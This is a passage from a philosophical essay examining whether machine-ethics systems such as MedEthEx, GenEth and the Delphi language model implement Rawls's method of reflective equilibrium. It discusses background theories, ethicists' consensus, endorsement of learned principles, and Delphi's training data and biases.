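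Many of these arguments are thought experiments that show what a principle implies. Others concern the conditions under which people should choose a principle, as Rawls's original position does. One could adapt the original position to medicine by asking which rule about refusals people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be doctors or patients, or whether they would understand their own illness. Someone who might refuse a treatment because of a false rumour has a reason to want a persistent doctor. This argument supports a rule on the ground that people would choose it under fair conditions, so it doesn't depend on how well the rule fits anyone's verdicts.

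The choice situation itself needs support. In an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniels writes that Rawls drew this support from theories about persons as free and equal, the role of justice in society, and fair procedure. Holmgren (1989), in *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium*, notes that Daniels accepts that some of these theories are themselves moral. Rawls also asked whether people raised under a set of principles could keep to them with less strain than people raised under the alternatives, which is partly a question for psychology. A hospital might similarly reject the MedEthEx principle if it made doctors press patients over every slight discomfort and they soon stopped following it. The four training verdicts provide no evidence about whether doctors would stop.

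This standard account owes more to Daniels than to Rawls. The course notes *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) point out that Rawls considered moral theory largely independent of other parts of philosophy and never explicitly let non-moral theories change during the process. Comparing rival principles and consulting background theories are therefore separate tasks, and a program might do one without the other.

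### Accidental generalisations

In the four cases that trained MedEthEx, the two patients whose refusals the doctor should accept have infections, and the two she should try again to persuade have growths. The rule "accept refusals of treatment for infections, and try again with growths" therefore fits every verdict. Nobody would adopt this rule, even though it is much shorter than the principle MedEthEx learned.

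Scientists face the same problem when they separate laws from generalisations that just happen to be true. Every coin in a jar may be copper, but this gives us no reason to think the next coin somebody drops in will be. The generalisation that copper conducts electricity is a law, and it fits into a wider theory of metals. Daniels thinks background theories can do the same for ethics, by giving us a reason to accept a principle besides its match with the verdicts.

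A theory can do this only if it has independent support. Suppose the ethicists defend the rule that a doctor should accept every fully autonomous refusal, and add a theory of autonomy under which decisions based on long-standing religious beliefs are fully autonomous. If they support the theory only with their verdict that the doctor should accept the religious patient's refusal, it adds no support for the rule, because they are counting the same verdict twice.

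Daniels's independence constraint rules this out. It requires that "interesting, nontrivial portions" of the judgments behind the background theories differ from those behind the principles. The ethicists' theory of autonomy would satisfy the constraint if they also drew on other judgments, such as those about when a contract or a confession is voluntary.

The philosopher D. W. Haslett objected that people could satisfy the constraint artificially, by withholding some judgments from the principles and later using them as fresh support for the background theory. Knight replies in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that the constraint doesn't permit this, because a judgment that supports a principle must be counted as support for that principle, even if this leaves the background theory without other support.

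It is harder to say which judgments support a principle. In equilibrium the principles should yield all of a person's considered judgments, so every judgment seems to support them and none is left to support the background theories independently. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* considers the answer that a judgment constrains a principle if the person once revised the principle because of it. A program that logged its revisions could apply this test more reliably than most people.

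Programmers already do something similar when they test a learned rule on cases they kept out of training. The Andersons did this in part when they compared GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists. But such a test compares the principle only with more verdicts of the same kind, while Daniels wants support from judgments about something else.

### Would more cases do the same work?

The philosopher Michael DePaul suggested that considering enough cases is sufficient to eliminate accidental generalisations. The example of the infection rule supports his suggestion. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of a false rumour and will probably die without it. If the ethicists say that the doctor should press him, their judgement refutes the rule without any theory of why the type of disease is irrelevant.

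Adding more cases helps when the problem is which cases somebody happened to choose, but not when the problem is the judges' own bias. The hospital doctors who fear lawsuits would judge a thousand varied cases as they judged the first four, and each new verdict would seem to confirm that one should press every reluctant patient. To discover the mistake, someone has to ask how fear of a lawsuit affects a doctor's judgment, and answering that requires evidence from outside the set of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Holmgren, suggests that it may be best to combine the two approaches.

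Cases also differ only in the features that someone thought to vary. Even if the ethicists judged all 18 MedEthEx profiles, the program couldn't learn whether a patient's age matters, because the profiles don't include it. Whoever left age out must have assumed that it was irrelevant or already reflected in the scores, and that assumption is a small piece of moral theory adopted before the program received any verdicts.

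### Where a theory could enter rule induction

In inductive logic programming, background knowledge can include both facts and general definitions. In Cropper and Dumančić's toy problem about who is happy, it is the list of facts about who builds with lego and who enjoys it. A programmer could also define the conditions for a fully autonomous decision. A learner with that definition and facts about patients could then work out whether a refusal is autonomous, which MedEthEx leaves to an expert.

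A learner's background knowledge has little in common with a person's background theories except the name. The learner usually treats its background knowledge as true, so when a verdict conflicts with a rule, it changes the rule and never the definitions it was given. Those definitions provide only the terms in which to write rules, whereas a background theory gives a person a reason to prefer one principle to another. The person can also reject the theory if its consequences are bad enough.

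MedEthEx takes its list of duties from Beauchamp and Childress, so it relies on moral theory before learning starts. GenEth starts without a list and derives features from the cases, but Anderson and Anderson still assume that an action's moral character depends only on how far it satisfies or violates duties. They defend this as the "distilled core of ethical decision making" and say they see no need to describe more complex relationships between features.

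Some moral theories don't have this form. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim proposed a deontological alternative to the Andersons' approach, one based on rules of conduct. They derive these rules from what it takes to act for consistent reasons. On their view, an action always rests on reasons, so one can write it as a conditional of the form "if these reasons apply, do this." The agent must then be able to believe rationally that the reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted the same way.

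In their example, a customer steals a watch because he would like one and can get away with it. If every customer with these reasons stole one, the shop would lock its watches up and he could no longer get away with it, so his reasons fail the test. The result depends on what would happen if others acted the same way, which no score for this one theft records. An ethicist could enter "passes the test" as a feature in GenEth, but she would have to carry out the test herself.

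Background theories would help a rule learner most when several principles fit the verdicts equally well. Three rules fit the four training verdicts, and they differ in how they weigh harm against lost benefit. A theory that explained why letting someone come to harm is worse than failing to make him better off would favour the MedEthEx principle, while a theory that denied the difference would favour equal weights. A programmer could build either theory into the search as a preference. At present, the program's bias toward few bounds determines which rule it selects. An explicit preference would be better because people could see it and argue about it, but the learner would still apply it without assessing it.

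### How a theory of autonomy could overturn the principle

Hooker and Kim also theorize that people violate someone's autonomy when they interfere with what he plans to do, usually through coercion, injury or suppression of his ability to reason. If you plan to cross the street as soon as no cars are coming, I violate your autonomy by pulling you back when the street is empty. Pulling you out of the path of a car you haven't seen doesn't violate it, because you never planned to cross in front of one.

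Hooker and Kim apply this theory to the Andersons' medication case, in which the system should not notify an overseer when a patient refuses a medicine of small benefit. They reply that notifying the overseer doesn't interfere with anything the patient plans to do. Even if he prefers that nobody be told, that preference is not a plan. If the report would make him lose privileges he plans to use, it could violate his autonomy, unless he gave informed consent to that arrangement beforehand.

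The same reasoning counts against the principle that MedEthEx learned, though Hooker and Kim don't apply it there. MedEthEx scores trying again as a mild violation of autonomy. On Hooker and Kim's theory, another conversation doesn't interfere with the patient's plan to refuse, because he can still refuse afterward. The two actions then respect his autonomy equally, so the differential on that duty is zero in all four cases.

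| Case | Verdict | Differentials in MedEthEx | Differentials under the new theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −4, −4, +3 | −4, −4, 0 |
| Virus symptoms | Accept | 0, −2, +2 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 | +2, +2, 0 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0, +4, −2 | 0, +4, 0 |

No duty now supports accepting a refusal in either of the first two cases, and no set of lower-bound clauses can fit all four verdicts. Any clause that covers the cancer case (+2, +2, 0) must also cover trying again in the antibiotic case (+4, +4, 0), where the ethicists' verdict is to accept the refusal. The principle fitted all four verdicts before the theory was introduced, and none of the verdicts has changed.

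The ethicists could reject the theory. A sick man may find it hard to keep refusing his doctor even if she never forces him, and respect for him may include accepting his refusal. Or they could accept the theory and withdraw their verdict on the antibiotic, because one more conversation is a small burden when a man is about to die. They would then also give up the rule that a doctor should accept every fully autonomous refusal, which that verdict supported.

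The theory can put this pressure on them because it satisfies the independence constraint. Hooker and Kim argue for the theory from the nature of action and the consistency of reasons, without using verdicts about refusals. GenEth checks that the right action does better on at least one duty, so if an ethicist entered the new scores, the program would reject the antibiotic case and prompt her for a missing feature. It would not prompt her to reconsider her verdict in light of the theory.

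Hooker and Kim's other objection to the Andersons' treatment of autonomy is weaker. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to raise its share price. To outweigh the benefit to ten thousand shareholders, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, though −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This assumes that the Andersons add up the scores, which they don't. A clause can set a bound on autonomy and none on benefit, as MedEthEx's first clause does. Whether the clause applies then doesn't depend on how much others benefit.

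### Could the agreed verdicts all be wrong?

Hooker and Kim object more broadly that the Andersons treat ethicists' intuitions as data. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have shown that irrelevant features of a situation can affect people's intuitions. They also think relying on intuition defeats the purpose of machine ethics, since one reason to build driverless cars is to avoid accidents caused by human error.

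The Andersons rely on experts. Hooker and Kim cite a review to show that experts do no better, but admit in a footnote that it deals with whether ethicists behave as they say people should. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman provide more direct evidence in a 2015 study, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

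Critics of Rawls had raised a more general form of this objection long before. Richard Brandt argued that making beliefs coherent justifies them only if some of them are already credible, and that firm conviction doesn't make a moral belief credible. "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" he asked. Kelly and McGrath point out that even the judgment that we are morally required to kill people at random could meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment.

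Peter Singer suggests how widely shared verdicts could be wrong. Many people think it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Singer attributes the difference to emotional responses that evolved when people could kill only at close range, and he sees no moral importance in how long a method of killing has been available.

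MedEthEx is fully exposed to this objection, as the example of the doctors who fear lawsuits shows.

In defense of reflective equilibrium, Knight replies that a belief somebody holds after clearing away obvious distortions is at least weak evidence, and that weak evidence can be decisive when there is no other evidence. He puts more weight on the next stage of the wide method, in which a person has to examine other people's views, including those of other societies, and theories of how upbringing shapes moral beliefs. Following DePaul, Knight also asks her to seek out experiences that offset the limits of her own, such as a film about people whose lives are very different from hers. If Singer's explanation persuades her, it becomes one of her background theories, and she can give up her verdict about the bridge.

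Daniels adds that Brandt's alternative is no safer from prejudice. Brandt would have people choose moral principles based on desires that have survived criticism using only facts and logic. But the society that shaped their moral judgments also shaped their desires, so its prejudices may remain in both.

These replies don't show that wide reflection always removes a bad judgment. Someone firmly committed to random killing might remain so after wide reflection. Defenders also have no account of how moral judgments detect what is right that is comparable to the account of how our eyes detect objects. They answer that logic and mathematics lack one too. Still, surviving this much criticism gives a person's views some support.

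A program that only fits a principle to verdicts can't claim the same credit, because it never exposes the verdicts to this criticism. The Andersons might answer that their ethicists had already done so. Buchanan and Brock wrote a book about medical decisions, and their verdicts may well reflect wide reading and careful argument. This is a good defence of the verdicts, but it doesn't extend to the learned principle, which the Andersons themselves say nobody had stated before. The ethicists would still have to compare that principle with its rivals after the program finished.

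Hooker and Kim's theory of autonomy seems to depend on judgments too, although they believe that they have removed all reliance on moral intuition. They call pulling a pedestrian back from an empty street "an obvious violation of autonomy", and a reader who disagreed would have reason to doubt the theory. They offer general claims to weigh against the verdicts, as the wide method requires.

### Is the wide method too open-ended to be a method?

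Another objection is that reflective equilibrium can absorb criticism. If a critic shows that some judgments are unreliable, the defender adds the criticism to her background theories and keeps using the method. Singer calls such a method "close to vacuous", and Joseph Raz concludes that it is not a method in moral philosophy, because it just returns us to the usual arguments about which views are best.

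*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* sets out the method of narrow equilibrium as a list of five steps. The list doesn't specify which side of a conflict to revise, but a programmer can supply a rule, as Beisbart and colleagues did. The wide method has no comparable list, and its material keeps growing. Every theory that bears on morality brings in further theories that bear on that theory, until Daniels seems to have "smuggled all the rest of philosophy" into the process.

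In a passage that Knight quotes, DePaul describes a conservative version of reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her judgments only to remove incoherence and according to how strongly she first held them. Once she has listed those commitments, he writes, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. An engineer could reasonably conclude that only the narrow version is suitable for implementation.

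T. M. Scanlon accepts much of the charge of emptiness, but he thinks the wide method still rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgments or principles is already justified on some other basis, or leaving out a class of considered judgments. The Andersons' procedure violates the method by this standard, because MedEthEx treats the verdicts as settled before learning begins, and neither MedEthEx nor GenEth accepts an ethicist's general convictions as data.

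Knight replies that critics such as Raz want a way of choosing between moral views that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment, and that no method in ethics can provide one. If he is right, a program can't either, but it could still help with a limited version of the wide method. It could store several rival principles, the theories an ethicist accepts, and a record of which judgments support each principle and theory. It could then check Daniels's constraint, or show the ethicist that three rules fit her verdicts and that a theory she already holds favours one of them. A person, or perhaps a language model, would have to supply the arguments, and the list of rival principles would be incomplete, as it was in Rawls's book.

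The ethicist would still have to judge whether each argument was good, and there is no set procedure for that. The conservative version avoids this problem only by assuming, as DePaul complains, that we begin moral inquiry with as much moral truth as we will ever have.

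## Whose equilibrium it is

Under reflective equilibrium, a good argument for a moral principle doesn't change a person's outlook unless it persuades her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if principles and theories don't persuade the person deliberating, "they do not move the equilibrium one iota". A person endorses a principle when she accepts it on reflection. Endorsement differs from fit, because a principle can match a doctor's judgment in every case even if the doctor has never heard of it.

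A principle can fit people's verdicts about cases even if they reject the principle itself. *Reflective equilibrium: individual or public?* (Baderin 2017) describes an experiment by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols on whether people deserve extra rewards for talents they were lucky to be born with. People rejected this as a general principle. But when given concrete cases in which one person outperformed another only through natural talent, they tended to say that the more talented person deserved more. A program trained on the answers about concrete cases would match them by learning that lucky talent deserves a reward, a principle people would reject when asked about it directly.

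We can leave some reasoning to machines even though we have to believe the conclusions ourselves. A shopkeeper can let a till add up a bill because the total is right whether or not she accepts it, and she can check the till. Reflective equilibrium has no such independent check on a moral principle. Part of the evidence for a principle is that people still find it credible after comparing it with their verdicts. Three of the four reasons for accepting a principle in Rawls's 1951 paper depend on how competent judges respond to it or to its results. Without those responses, the only reason left is the principle's fit with their original verdicts.

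### Describing an outlook and deciding what to believe

Scanlon (2003), in *Rawls on Justification*, distinguishes two aims someone might have in looking for principles that match considered judgments. On the descriptive interpretation, the aim is to characterise the moral outlook of some person or group. On the deliberative interpretation, the aim is to work out what to believe.

Rawls's writings give some support to both. In 1971 he suggested that one might at first think of moral philosophy as an attempt to describe our moral capacity, and compared this to describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. A grammar can be accurate even if the speaker has never seen it and couldn't follow it. The MedEthEx principle could likewise describe ethicists' verdicts accurately, although no ethicist had ever stated it.

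The two aims call for different responses when a principle conflicts with a verdict. If the aim is description, a verdict is a fact about the person who gave it, whether or not a principle fits it. Scanlon argues that the describer then seems to have nothing to go on except numbers. She should switch to another principle if it accounts for more verdicts, and otherwise keep her current principle and drop the verdicts that don't fit. This is close to what a noise-tolerant rule learner does. Scanlon thinks it is clearly not what Rawls had in mind, because for Rawls the conflict can lead the person to change her mind about the verdict.

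On Scanlon's account, then, the set of considered judgments can keep changing throughout the process, and the person whose judgments they are has to take part, because only she can revise them. He therefore treats the deliberative interpretation as primary. Even a researcher who only wants to describe someone's outlook in reflective equilibrium needs that person to make up her mind. The researcher might correctly predict that a doctor will withdraw her verdict about the man with the tablets once she sees the principle, but the verdict is still hers until she has thought about it and withdrawn it.

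MedEthEx is descriptive in that it treats verdicts as data and returns a principle that reproduces them. According to Mikhail, Rawls's doctoral dissertation divided an ethical theory into explication and justification. The program's work belongs to explication.

The Andersons could accept this and defend the descriptive interpretation, but then, as Scanlon points out, reflective equilibrium doesn't look like a method of justification at all. It describes moral outlooks accurately, but we need another method to choose between them. A hospital that learned what a group of ethicists thinks would still have to ask whether they are right.

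### Competent judges, or the reader and the author

The Andersons cite the 1951 *Outline*, and their program is closer to it than to *A Theory of Justice*. In the *Outline*, the standard form of a considered judgment is that, given these facts and these conflicting interests, this interest should have preference, with no reasons included. A MedEthEx training example has nearly the same form, pairing a case profile with the action that ethicists prefer.

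Rawls also says that somebody who applied the principles of an explication would only have to reach the same verdicts, and that the explication doesn't have to explain what caused the judgments. The Andersons call their principle "clearly implicit in the consensus judgments of the ethicists", and in this weak sense it is. But the rule that gives harm and lost benefit equal weight and the rule that favours benefit are also implicit in the four training verdicts.

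By 1971 Rawls was looking for principles to account for judgments together with their supporting reasons. Suppose one ethicist would accept the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic out of respect for his faith, and another because she thinks a second conversation would be pointless. MedEthEx would record their identical verdicts as the same training example. But the judgments differ once their reasons are included, and the two ethicists will probably disagree about a devout patient who might be open to persuasion.

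The two works also differ on whose judgments count. In 1951, Rawls counts the judgments of a class of competent judges. In 1971, he writes, in a passage that Baderin quotes, that "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count", and he uses other people's opinions only to clarify our own thinking.

Endorsement matters in the 1951 *Outline* as well as in the later work, however. The second test in the *Outline* requires competent judges to accept the principle, and Rawls hopes that some principles will win "free and willing allegiance". By that standard, the Andersons can collect verdicts from a group and look for a principle that nobody in the group has stated, but they then have to ask the group's members whether they accept it.

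### Who could be the reasoner?

The Andersons don't claim the program is a moral agent like a person. In their contribution to Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, they write that ethical machines can make ethical decisions and act on them, but lack the qualities that allow us to hold humans morally responsible. They count this as an advantage because they don't want machines to be able to act unethically, and want the blame for any misconduct to fall on designers and builders.

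Being responsible and having moral beliefs are different things, so this doesn't quite settle whether a machine could endorse a principle. For MedEthEx and GenEth there is a simpler reason to say no: they have no judgments apart from the ones that people enter, so no principle that fits those could seem wrong to them. (Language models make the question harder.)

The project's own ethicist is a much better candidate. She has seen the principles, and she agreed with GenEth on every question when the Andersons tested it. The Andersons also seem to believe the MedEthEx principle themselves, since they defend it by appeal to Ross's view of harm. It may well belong to an equilibrium of their own, and even a slightly wide one, because Ross's view is part of moral theory. But they don't compare the principle with the other rules that fit the same four verdicts, and they present it as the consensus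 of ethicists, not just as a principle they accept.

The user might also be the one seeking equilibrium. GenEth can trace its advice to a clause of the principle, and the clause to the cases behind it, so a doctor with enough time could check both against her own verdicts. More often, she would follow the advice because experts agreed on the cases. That can be sensible, as with a dosing guideline, but she would be relying on someone else's reflection. Scanlon allows that other people's results can be relevant to us, but says seeking reflective equilibrium is something "we each must carry out for ourselves".

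A hospital needs its doctors to treat patients well and consistently, but it may not care whether each of them reaches an equilibrium about refusals. Still, somebody should have accepted the rule on its merits before the hospital imposes it, and the advisor's users can't all assume that somebody else has.

### A consensus that nobody holds

The remaining possibility is that the equilibrium belongs to the ethicists as a group. Anderson and Anderson want principles "determined through a consensus of ethicists". But a principle can fit several people's verdicts even if all of them reject it.

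Suppose three ethicists consider patients whose refusals are not fully autonomous. One thinks only harm justifies a second attempt, another thinks only a lost benefit does, and the third would accept every refusal.

| Ethicist's rule | Harm only | Lost benefit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again if there is harm | Try again | Accept | Try again |
| Try again if there is a lost benefit | Accept | Try again | Try again |
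| Accept every refusal | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| **Majority verdict** | Accept | Accept | Try again |

The majority verdicts are consistent, and a rule learner would at once find a simple rule that fits them all: try again only if there is both harm and a lost benefit. Each ethicist's own rule matches her own verdicts perfectly, so all three may be in narrow reflective equilibrium. None of them accepts the learned rule, though each agrees with its verdicts in two cases out of three.

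The Andersons could avoid this example by using only cases on which all the ethicists agree, which would exclude all three of these. Unanimity makes the verdicts more secure, but it doesn't make the principle more secure, because ethicists who agree on the four MedEthEx training cases can still hold any of the three rules that fit them. Those who hold either of the other two rules would reject the program's principle once they considered the man whose tablets would only prevent slight discomfort.

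A group might hold a principle that its members don't. A hospital committee, for example, might adopt the rule about harm and lost benefit as a compromise, and its members might support the policy because the vote was fair. They would then have a reason to follow the rule without believing it is the right account of when to press a patient. Baderin separates the question of whether to follow a rule from the question of whether it is right by treating reflective equilibrium as a way of finding out what is true in ethics, not as a democratic procedure.

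Rawls's later work includes a shared form of the method, which he calls general reflective equilibrium. As Baderin explains it, people with different moral and religious outlooks reach it when each accepts the same conception of justice within their own wide equilibrium. So every member has to accept a principle for the equilibrium to be shared, not just one person.

### Five ethicists and 28 questions

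Anderson and Anderson consulted several ethicists about the principles that GenEth produced. They call the test they used an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. It has 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60 per cent of the questions are training cases. For instance, the driving questions are the six training cases and two new ones. In one new case, a driver slightly exceeds the speed limit. In the other, a driver brakes for a bale of hay, with no mention of a vehicle close behind.

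Five ethicists answered the questions, and 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 per cent, agreed with GenEth's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed on all 28 questions. The other four agreed in 95 of their 112 answers, or about 85 per cent. The one who disagreed most often did so seven times.

This is a respectable result. It suggests that the verdicts the Andersons entered for the training cases were not peculiar to their project, and that the principles extend sensibly to new cases. Anderson and Anderson go further and conclude that there is a consensus among the ethicists, since a majority of them agreed with the system in all 28 dilemmas.

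The majority depends on the project's own ethicist more than this suggests. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 dilemmas, and no dilemma had more than two dissenters, so six dilemmas must have had two dissenters and five must have had one. On the six with two dissenters, which make up more than a fifth of all the dilemmas, the four outside ethicists split evenly and the project's ethicist made the majority.

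The most contested domain was the reconsideration of refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx addresses. In their 2009 article, the Andersons had written that they believed bioethicists agreed about such cases. They responded to the test by saying that this domain is ethically sensitive, so autonomous systems are less likely to operate in it. That response is consistent with their policy of keeping machines away from contested decisions, but it weakens the claim that the MedEthEx principle is implicit in a consensus.

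Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to emphasise the ethically relevant features would increase agreement. They may be right, because ethicists reading the same short description can imagine different patients. But the relevant features are those in the principle, so emphasising them also nudges the reader towards the principle's answer.

The test compares only which action each ethicist prefers, so even a high rate of agreement doesn't show that any of them accepts the principle behind GenEth's answers. Each of the three ethicists in the example above agrees with the majority rule two times out of three, and adding enough easy cases would bring that rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

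The Andersons could have learned more from the 17 disagreements than from the 123 agreements. The disagreements are the confrontations that the fourth test in the *Outline* calls for. For each one, the Andersons could have shown the ethicist the clause that gave the opposite answer and asked whether the clause or her verdict now seemed mistaken. If she withdrew the verdict, the principle would have gained support that agreement cannot provide. If she stood by it, the Andersons would have learned that at least one competent judge rejects what the principle implies.

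### The ethicist and the program together

The best reply to all this is that the program was never meant to reflect on its own. When the Andersons wrote in 2006 that their method essentially adopts Rawls's, the method included the people who choose the dilemmas, supply the verdicts and consider the results. They likewise describe GenEth as working "through a dialog with ethicists". On this view, the program and the ethicist carry out the method together. The program makes the principle explicit and exposes inconsistencies, and the ethicist reflects and revises.

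Rawls's account of moral theory suggests a similar division of labour. In a passage that Scanlon quotes from *The Independence of Moral Theory*, Rawls describes the moral theorist as an observer who sets out the structure of people's moral conceptions. Someone who studies her own conception has to keep this role apart from her role as the person who holds it. That is hard to do alone, since most of us describe our principles flatteringly. A rule learned from an ethicist's verdicts reproduces them whether or not she likes what they have in common.

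GenEth's interface suits this purpose quite well. It displays the current principle in ordinary language, clause by clause, and updates it as the ethicist enters cases. A graph links each clause to the cases that satisfy it, and a help system suggests what type of case might refine the principle. If a clause looks wrong to her, she can look up the cases behind it, reconsider her verdicts and edit or delete them. She does the revising herself, as Scanlon requires.

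This defence shows that an ethicist could use GenEth to seek at least a narrow reflective equilibrium, which is different from showing that GenEth models the method. A person can also seek reflective equilibrium with a notebook, and the notebook doesn't model the method. GenEth is more help than a notebook because it can show the ethicist a principle she hadn't thought of. Unlike a good colleague, though, it doesn't question a verdict that contradicts no other verdict, or mention rival principles that fit equally well. How much of the method the program carries out depends on what the ethicist has to do without its help.

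To find out whether ethicists have actually used it this way, we would need a record of their sessions. The record would have to begin before the ethicist sees any principle, with her verdicts, her reasons and how sure she is of each. It would then have to show which principle appeared, which of her verdicts it contradicted, what she changed and why. A deleted case wouldn't show that she had changed her mind, since she might delete it to get a tidier principle while believing the verdict as firmly as ever. Asking her about the case again a few weeks later, without the program, would help show whether her view had changed.

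Researchers would also have to check that she accepted the principle on its merits. The MedEthEx principle and the rule that gives harm and lost benefit equal weight both fit the four verdicts. Researchers could show each rule to a different group of ethicists and tell both groups that a program had learned it from those verdicts. If nearly everyone endorsed the rule they were shown, their endorsement would mainly be evidence that they trusted the program.

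The 2014 paper on GenEth reports training cases, a learned principle and the answers to the test, but it contains no record of this kind. The dialogue about medication in the earlier paper comes closer, but the ethicist keeps her verdicts both times a contradiction arises.

### Verdicts from the public

Philosophers who bring other people into reflective equilibrium face similar questions. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed people about disadvantage for their book *Disadvantage* (2007) and called their approach public reflective equilibrium. They say they revised their own theory in response to the interviewees, who contributed theories as well as intuitions.

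Baderin compares this description with what they did. They added one item to their list of human capabilities because interviewees stressed the importance of communicating in the local language. More typically, they reinterpreted what interviewees said to fit their existing categories. She could make this criticism because the book shows what changed and what didn't. A record of GenEth sessions would allow the same scrutiny.

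Baderin thinks that Wolff and de-Shalit ask too much of the public, because most people don't hold anything as structured as a moral principle, and a group has no obvious way to adjust many conflicting judgments and principles together. She would ask the public only for verdicts about cases, and have a philosopher propose principles and do all the adjusting.

| Approach | Source of verdicts | Source of principles | Who adjusts them |
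|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels | The philosopher | The philosopher | The philosopher |
| Wolff and de-Shalit | Philosopher and public | Philosopher and public | The philosopher, perhaps with the public |
| Baderin | The public | The philosopher | The philosopher |
| MedEthEx | Ethicists | The program | The program, which changes only principles |
| GenEth | An ethicist | The program | The program for principles, the ethicist for verdicts and descriptions |

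Baderin's main reason is that verdicts can't independently support a principle that helped to produce them. Philosophers are especially likely to let a principle shape their verdicts, because they can see which theory a case will support or undermine, and they may have built careers on one of those theories. Rawls excluded verdicts that a judge reaches by consciously applying principles, but Baderin thinks this is too weak, because someone who has absorbed a principle can apply it without noticing. She compares the public to independent coders, who classify observations for scientists without knowing what result the experimenter hopes for.

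This objection applies to the Andersons' choice of ethicists as judges, since the ethicists' verdict on the religious patient may rest on a rule that the program later appears to discover. Baderin thinks that knowing such rules helps people assess principles but makes them worse sources of verdicts. On that view, the Andersons have the roles backwards, because they take verdicts from ethicists and leave the principles largely to a program.

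Under the standard in Rawls's early paper, they could also ask other people. The *Outline* says that a competent judge needs no more than normal intelligence, and that she should know the interests in conflict from experience or by imagining them carefully. For cases about refusing treatment, nurses and former patients might qualify at least as well as philosophers.

Baderin argues that researchers can guard against careless answers from untrained people by controlling the conditions in which they judge, screening out participants who don't meet those conditions, and looking for suspicious patterns, such as verdicts that vary with social class and may therefore reflect self-interest. Members of the public will also disagree with one another, so she would start from the majority verdict on each case and give it less weight against a plausible principle when the majority is narrow.

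This sounds like the voting that produced a rule nobody held, but Baderin's philosopher doesn't have to accept the pattern in the votes. She can ask why people voted as they did and reject some of the verdicts. If Scanlon is right that only the people who hold a judgment can revise it, she can't revise the public's judgments. She revises her own view, using the public's verdicts as evidence. Baderin accepts this, since she describes the process as one that the individual philosopher owns and controls.

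So in her version of public reflective equilibrium, the equilibrium is the philosopher's. The people who supplied the verdicts may never see the principle, and some of them might reject it. If a hospital wanted a rule about refusals that its patients could also accept, it would have to ask them about the rule as well as the cases.

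## Whether models trained on human judgments supply the missing parts

Delphi is a language model, a neural network that learns patterns from large amounts of text. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and users could type in a short description of an action and get back a judgment such as "it's rude". Delphi took its verdicts from the public, as Baderin's philosopher would, but nobody proposed principles to fit them.

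### What Delphi learned

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built Delphi's training data by merging existing collections into 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Many of the situations come from an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. About 480,000 entries are general statements to accept or reject, such as "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend". Delphi, unlike the Andersons' programs, therefore learned from general convictions as well as verdicts.

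Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8 per cent of entries kept out of training, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds GPT-4, at 79.5 per cent. These comparisons favour Delphi because it had trained on more than a million entries in the same format. GPT-3's agreement with the crowdworkers rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some examples.

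Delphi handled context well. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It was much less reliable with unusual questions. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi classified spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got racist and pro-genocidal answers from it, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

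Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of the roughly 8,000 statements, most often those about poor, homeless or otherwise disadvantaged people. When the researchers changed the wording to "*should* have the right", it rejected only 0.2 per cent. So for around 90 combinations of group and right, Delphi must have accepted that the group should have the right but rejected the statement that it does.

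The two answers can be consistent, because people may lack in practice a right they ought to have. But a person who gave both could notice the tension and ask herself which one she meant. Delphi answers each question separately and doesn't compare its answers.

### How much of Rawls is in Delphi

Jiang and colleagues trace their model, Delphi, to Rawls's 1951 *Outline*. They read the *Outline* as a plan to find shared patterns in many people's judgments, and say that Rawls did not let principles correct those judgments until 1971. They acknowledge that Delphi "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium" and present it as the bottom-up half.

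This claim is more modest than the Andersons', but it still overstates how much of the *Outline*'s procedure Delphi follows. The *Outline*'s fourth test already lets a principle overrule a judgment. The paper also requires judges to know the relevant facts, but a crowdworker who reads "ignoring a phone call" doesn't know who is calling or why.

Delphi's larger omission is that it doesn't produce a principle. The Andersons' program, MedEthEx, turns four verdicts into clauses that a doctor can read and dispute. Training Delphi on 1.7 million judgments sets 11 billion network parameters, which can be used to predict the next verdict but don't give a rule. Nobody could apply those parameters to a case themselves, so Delphi doesn't provide an explication in Rawls's sense. In this respect it carries out less of Rawls's procedure than MedEthEx, though it covers vastly more of everyday life. One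 could run a rule learner on Delphi's answers, but the rule learner would then be doing the induction.

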